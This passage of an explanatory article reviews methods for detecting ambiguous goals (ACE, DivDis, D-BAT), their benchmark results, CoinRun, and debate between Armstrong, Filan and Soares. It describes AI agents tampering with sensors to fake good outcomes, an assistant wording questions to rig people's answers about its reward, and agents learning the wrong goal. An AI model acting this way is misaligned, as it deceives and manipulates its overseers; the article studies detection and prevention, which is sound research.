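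These comparisons are averages over the six datasets. On the three more realistic ones, ACE with a minimum of 50% generally had the best accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of features that a method classified least accurately. D-BAT needs its first network to learn one feature cleanly, and it did poorly when neither feature was much simpler than the other. DivDis recovered birds better than backgrounds and hair colour better than gender, although the training labels fitted either feature in each pair.

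The researchers also had to adjust ACE to the data. In the photographs of faces, dark-haired women were 49 times as common as blond men. A version of ACE that requires equal numbers of both would soon run out of blond men and have to force disagreement about other people. For the realistic datasets, the researchers therefore set one minimum for all disagreements combined. That version did worse on the balanced datasets.

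They ran another test on bird pictures in which the training data included some exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE, minimum of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
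| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

ACE's clearest advantage is in recognising the background. Its lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs. Setting the minimum too low reduced ACE's worst-group score by 17 points, which was nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training.

An engineer with no labels for the new data would have to estimate the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many minimums and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on the artificial pictures and a moderate one on the realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off after looking at the true mix rates and test results, so the cut-off still needs testing on data that wasn't used to choose it.

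### When disagreement isn't enough

Benoit and colleagues had already examined DivDis and D-BAT in 2023. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate differed from the one that suited the method. On more realistic pictures, using the second-best network design or pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Success on a standard image test didn't reliably indicate which design to choose.

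The right network design also depended on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues picked two misleading rules for sorting small photographs, both of which fitted the training data perfectly. A simple network tended to learn one rule, and ResNet18, a standard image network, tended to learn the other. The researchers then trained both networks with D-BAT and changed only the unlabelled photographs. When these always contradicted the simple network's rule, the simple network scored 89% and ResNet18 scored 57%. When they contradicted ResNet18's rule instead, the simple network scored 55% and ResNet18 scored 77%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

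Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from finding more than two rules, and they proved that variety alone does little to guarantee that one of the rules is right. For 1,000 new cases, there can be 1,999 rules such that any two agree on at most half the cases and none is right on more than half. These methods work because networks tend to learn some rules and not others, and the right rule is sometimes among those they tend to learn.

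ACE addresses the mix rate problem, but it isn't clear that it addresses the network design problem. Daniels and colleagues used the same network design for all their photographs, so their results don't show how much that choice matters. They also acknowledge that classifiers can disagree because of irrelevant features. For example, two classifiers could fit the labelled birds perfectly but disagree about new ones based on how bright the picture is.

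Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, object that training models to disagree on separate new data takes a lot of computation. They instead encourage the models to disagree on difficult training examples, which makes the approach practical for much larger datasets. This is less useful when the features are completely correlated, because even the difficult examples don't separate them.

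### Smiling faces and moved coins

Aligned AI's work on ACE grew out of a benchmark it released in 2022. The benchmark's labelled images are the captioned faces that Armstrong described to AXRP, in which the expression and the word always match, but in some of the unlabelled images they don't. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. The company later used ACE to separate expressions from red and blue bars, even though colour is much easier for a network to learn.

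In 2023 the company applied ACE to CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues report that their ACE agent solved this problem without any new information about the reward. According to Fortune (2023), the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it went for the coin. Armstrong told the magazine he had seen good progress with half as many and that the company hoped to need none.

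Because those examples are unlabelled, they can show that the coin and the end of the level have separated, but not which one the designers wanted. Without new reward information, an agent must either rely on a built-in preference or satisfy both readings by getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Either approach could work well in CoinRun. But a game in which the coin was a decoy could look exactly the same in training, and a preference for coins would be a mistake in that game.

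### Detecting tampered measurements

An AI that reports a safe outcome may have produced one, or it may have interfered with the sensors. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two existing collections of such cases, one about a diamond in a vault and the other of generated stories. The measurements were known to be accurate in the labelled cases, but about 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the unlabelled cases were fake.

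ACE has an unusual advantage on this task because the classifier for the real outcome can be identified without labels. An agent has no reason to tamper with the measurements when the outcome is good, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" can disagree only when the first is true and the second is false. The classifier that outputs "no" in those cases must be the one for the real outcome.

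A method's score is the chance that it ranks a real good outcome above a fake one. The best method scored 0.985 on the diamond cases and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the best method on the diamond cases. On the stories, ACE did clearly better than DivDis and the simpler methods, but not as well as the best method.

The best method learns from cases in which the sensors contradict one another, as they would if an agent disabled one camera but missed another. ACE doesn't use such cases, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering never made the sensors disagree, but these tests don't show that it would. The language models had only 350 million and one billion parameters, and a more capable agent might make fake outcomes much harder to tell from real ones.

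### Asking people

DivDis normally chooses between its heads using labels for the cases they disagree about most. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, although one was sometimes enough. In their tests with complete correlation, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels. A person can also choose without labelling anything new, by checking which part of each picture a head relies on. For example, a radiologist could reject a head that relied on chest drains.

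Armstrong told AXRP that asking people was a practical stopgap for systems much less capable than humans but would eventually stop working. He thought it was harder to get the right interpretation onto the list of candidates than to pick it out. Benoit and colleagues also treat finding the candidates as the critical step, because a rule that isn't on the list can't be chosen later.

A more capable system might also influence the answers. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its reward is for clicks or for smiles, and it could score 10 if the answer is clicks but only 2 if it is smiles. Its expected score is 6 if it asks a fair question, but 10 if it can word the question so that people always say "clicks".

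In 2020 Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues called a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the answer it should expect on average. In this example, the chance of hearing "clicks" would have to stay at 50% however the assistant asked. They proved that a process is unriggable if it only discovers facts that the agent can't affect. This condition is hard to meet when people don't yet have an opinion, because the wording of the question may help to form it.

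### Acting before anyone has answered

A system can also try to do reasonably well on every reading. Armstrong suggested on AXRP that the system could add up the logarithms of its scores on the different readings. Doubling a score then always adds the same amount, so a huge gain on one reading counts for less and a near-total loss on another counts heavily. He thinks this suits human values because people disagree about how to weigh art against lives, but few of their answers lead to a world without art or without people.

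Suppose an assistant can either solve a person's problem, which scores 0.8 for clicks and 0.8 for smiles, or tell jokes, which scores 0.2 for clicks and 3 for smiles. Averaging the scores ranks the jokes higher, by 1.6 to 0.8. Adding their logarithms ranks solving the problem higher, but only narrowly (−0.45 to −0.51), and would rank the jokes higher if they scored 10 for smiles. Logarithms therefore reduce the risk that one very high score will decide the choice, but don't remove it.

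Readings that are exact opposites are harder to combine. In Daniel Filan's example, an AI can't tell whether he will want a low bank balance once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Adding logarithms works no better than averaging in this case. If one reading scores the balance from 0 to 1 and the other scores it from 1 to 0, the sum of the logarithms is highest when the balance is exactly halfway, even though each reading scores one of the extremes highest.

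Armstrong agreed that compromise doesn't work when values are strictly opposed. An AI could serve both human flourishing and a wish for more paperclips, but not both flourishing and a wish for extreme suffering. He called his proposal a placeholder. When Filan asked how a programmer would exclude unexplained reversals, Armstrong suggested scoring each reading on several criteria, including simplicity, not reversing at random, and fitting people's preferences about how their own values should develop. That seems workable if people specify the criteria, but the method then depends heavily on human judgement.

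The objection applies to D-BAT because its penalty is lowest for a second rule that matches the first on every old case and contradicts it on every new one. Filan's strange reading of his bank balance is a rule of this kind. In practice, such rules are hard for networks to learn unless old and new cases look different.

A third precaution is to preserve whatever never varied in training, as Armstrong's penalty for unfamiliar worlds is meant to do. Armstrong also hopes to rule out wireheading entirely. He told the podcast AXRP there was a 40% chance that some formula could define it without referring to human values. If so, an AI trained on videos of happy people could discard "make more such videos" as its goal. He believes the next most plausible reading would be close to what people want, though he said he hadn't proved this.

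Preserving everything familiar can be costly, though. A hospital that had followed this rule in 1950 would never have used a ventilator.

### Labels that record a choice

These remedies do different things depending on whether the new case already has a right answer.

| Remedy | In a proxy failure | In a case of indeterminacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training several readings | May find the right one | May show what people have to decide |
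| Asking for labels | Can identify the right reading | Records a decision or a disagreement |
| Compromising between readings | Limits the harm until someone answers | Can be a lasting policy |
| Preserving familiar conditions | Avoids some cases in which the proxy fails | Postpones the decision |

New labels for the collapsed-lung program would be evidence about an existing fact, whereas labels for Mollaret and Goulon's patients in 1959 would have recorded the doctors' opinions about what "dead" should mean. Labels from sixteen doctors might have favored one head with no errors, and labels from sixteen other doctors might have favored the other head.

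Keeping several classifiers could still be useful here, because they could represent the range of opinion. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares preserving disagreement between models with suppressing it, on tasks where labelers disagree. Which worked better depended on how the labelers disagreed. A system would therefore need to record who disagreed and about what, which a single label per case doesn't include.

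The people affected by a decision as serious as whether someone is dead also have a claim to take part in it. A legislature can hear their objections and change its mind later. An algorithm that picks the most accurate head can identify cases for a legislature to discuss, but its accuracy score doesn't determine what the law should be.

### Does this help with more powerful AI?

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, criticised the programme in July 2022. He worried that an AI's abilities might suddenly start to work far outside its training while its goals did not. He thought that asking for labels on ambiguous cases was sensible, fairly shallow and embarrassing not to try, but that it didn't provide a way to make such an AI pursue any chosen concept in the first place. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared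 the relationship between making an image classifier cautious and making a powerful AI safe to that between building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

Soares was more positive about the broader aim. He said that work on model splintering might help with the central problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. He called this assessment high praise by his standards.

Gorman replied that some of the methods might carry over to more capable systems, but admitted that this was a hope. Armstrong answered that the aim was to update an AI's reward whenever its model of the world changed, so that its goals would keep up with its abilities. He said that philosophy and mathematics had stopped producing new insights for the time being, and that even simple experiments with images had already taught him something. When an algorithm flags a smiling face marked "sad" for clarification,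 for example, people can see which interpretations it is comparing. He later told AXRP that the experiments were meant to help develop a theory that would apply to both image classifiers and a superintelligence, and that he didn't expect to build up from one to the other.

In his reply, Armstrong explains why the experiments might be worthwhile, but he doesn't answer Soares's objection. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all produce classifiers, and a classifier that correctly recognises human flourishing doesn't make an AI pursue it. The tampering tests come closest to the problem Soares described, because they concern an agent that might deceive its overseers. But in those tests, ACE classifies the outcomes of another system's actions and doesn't change that system's goals.
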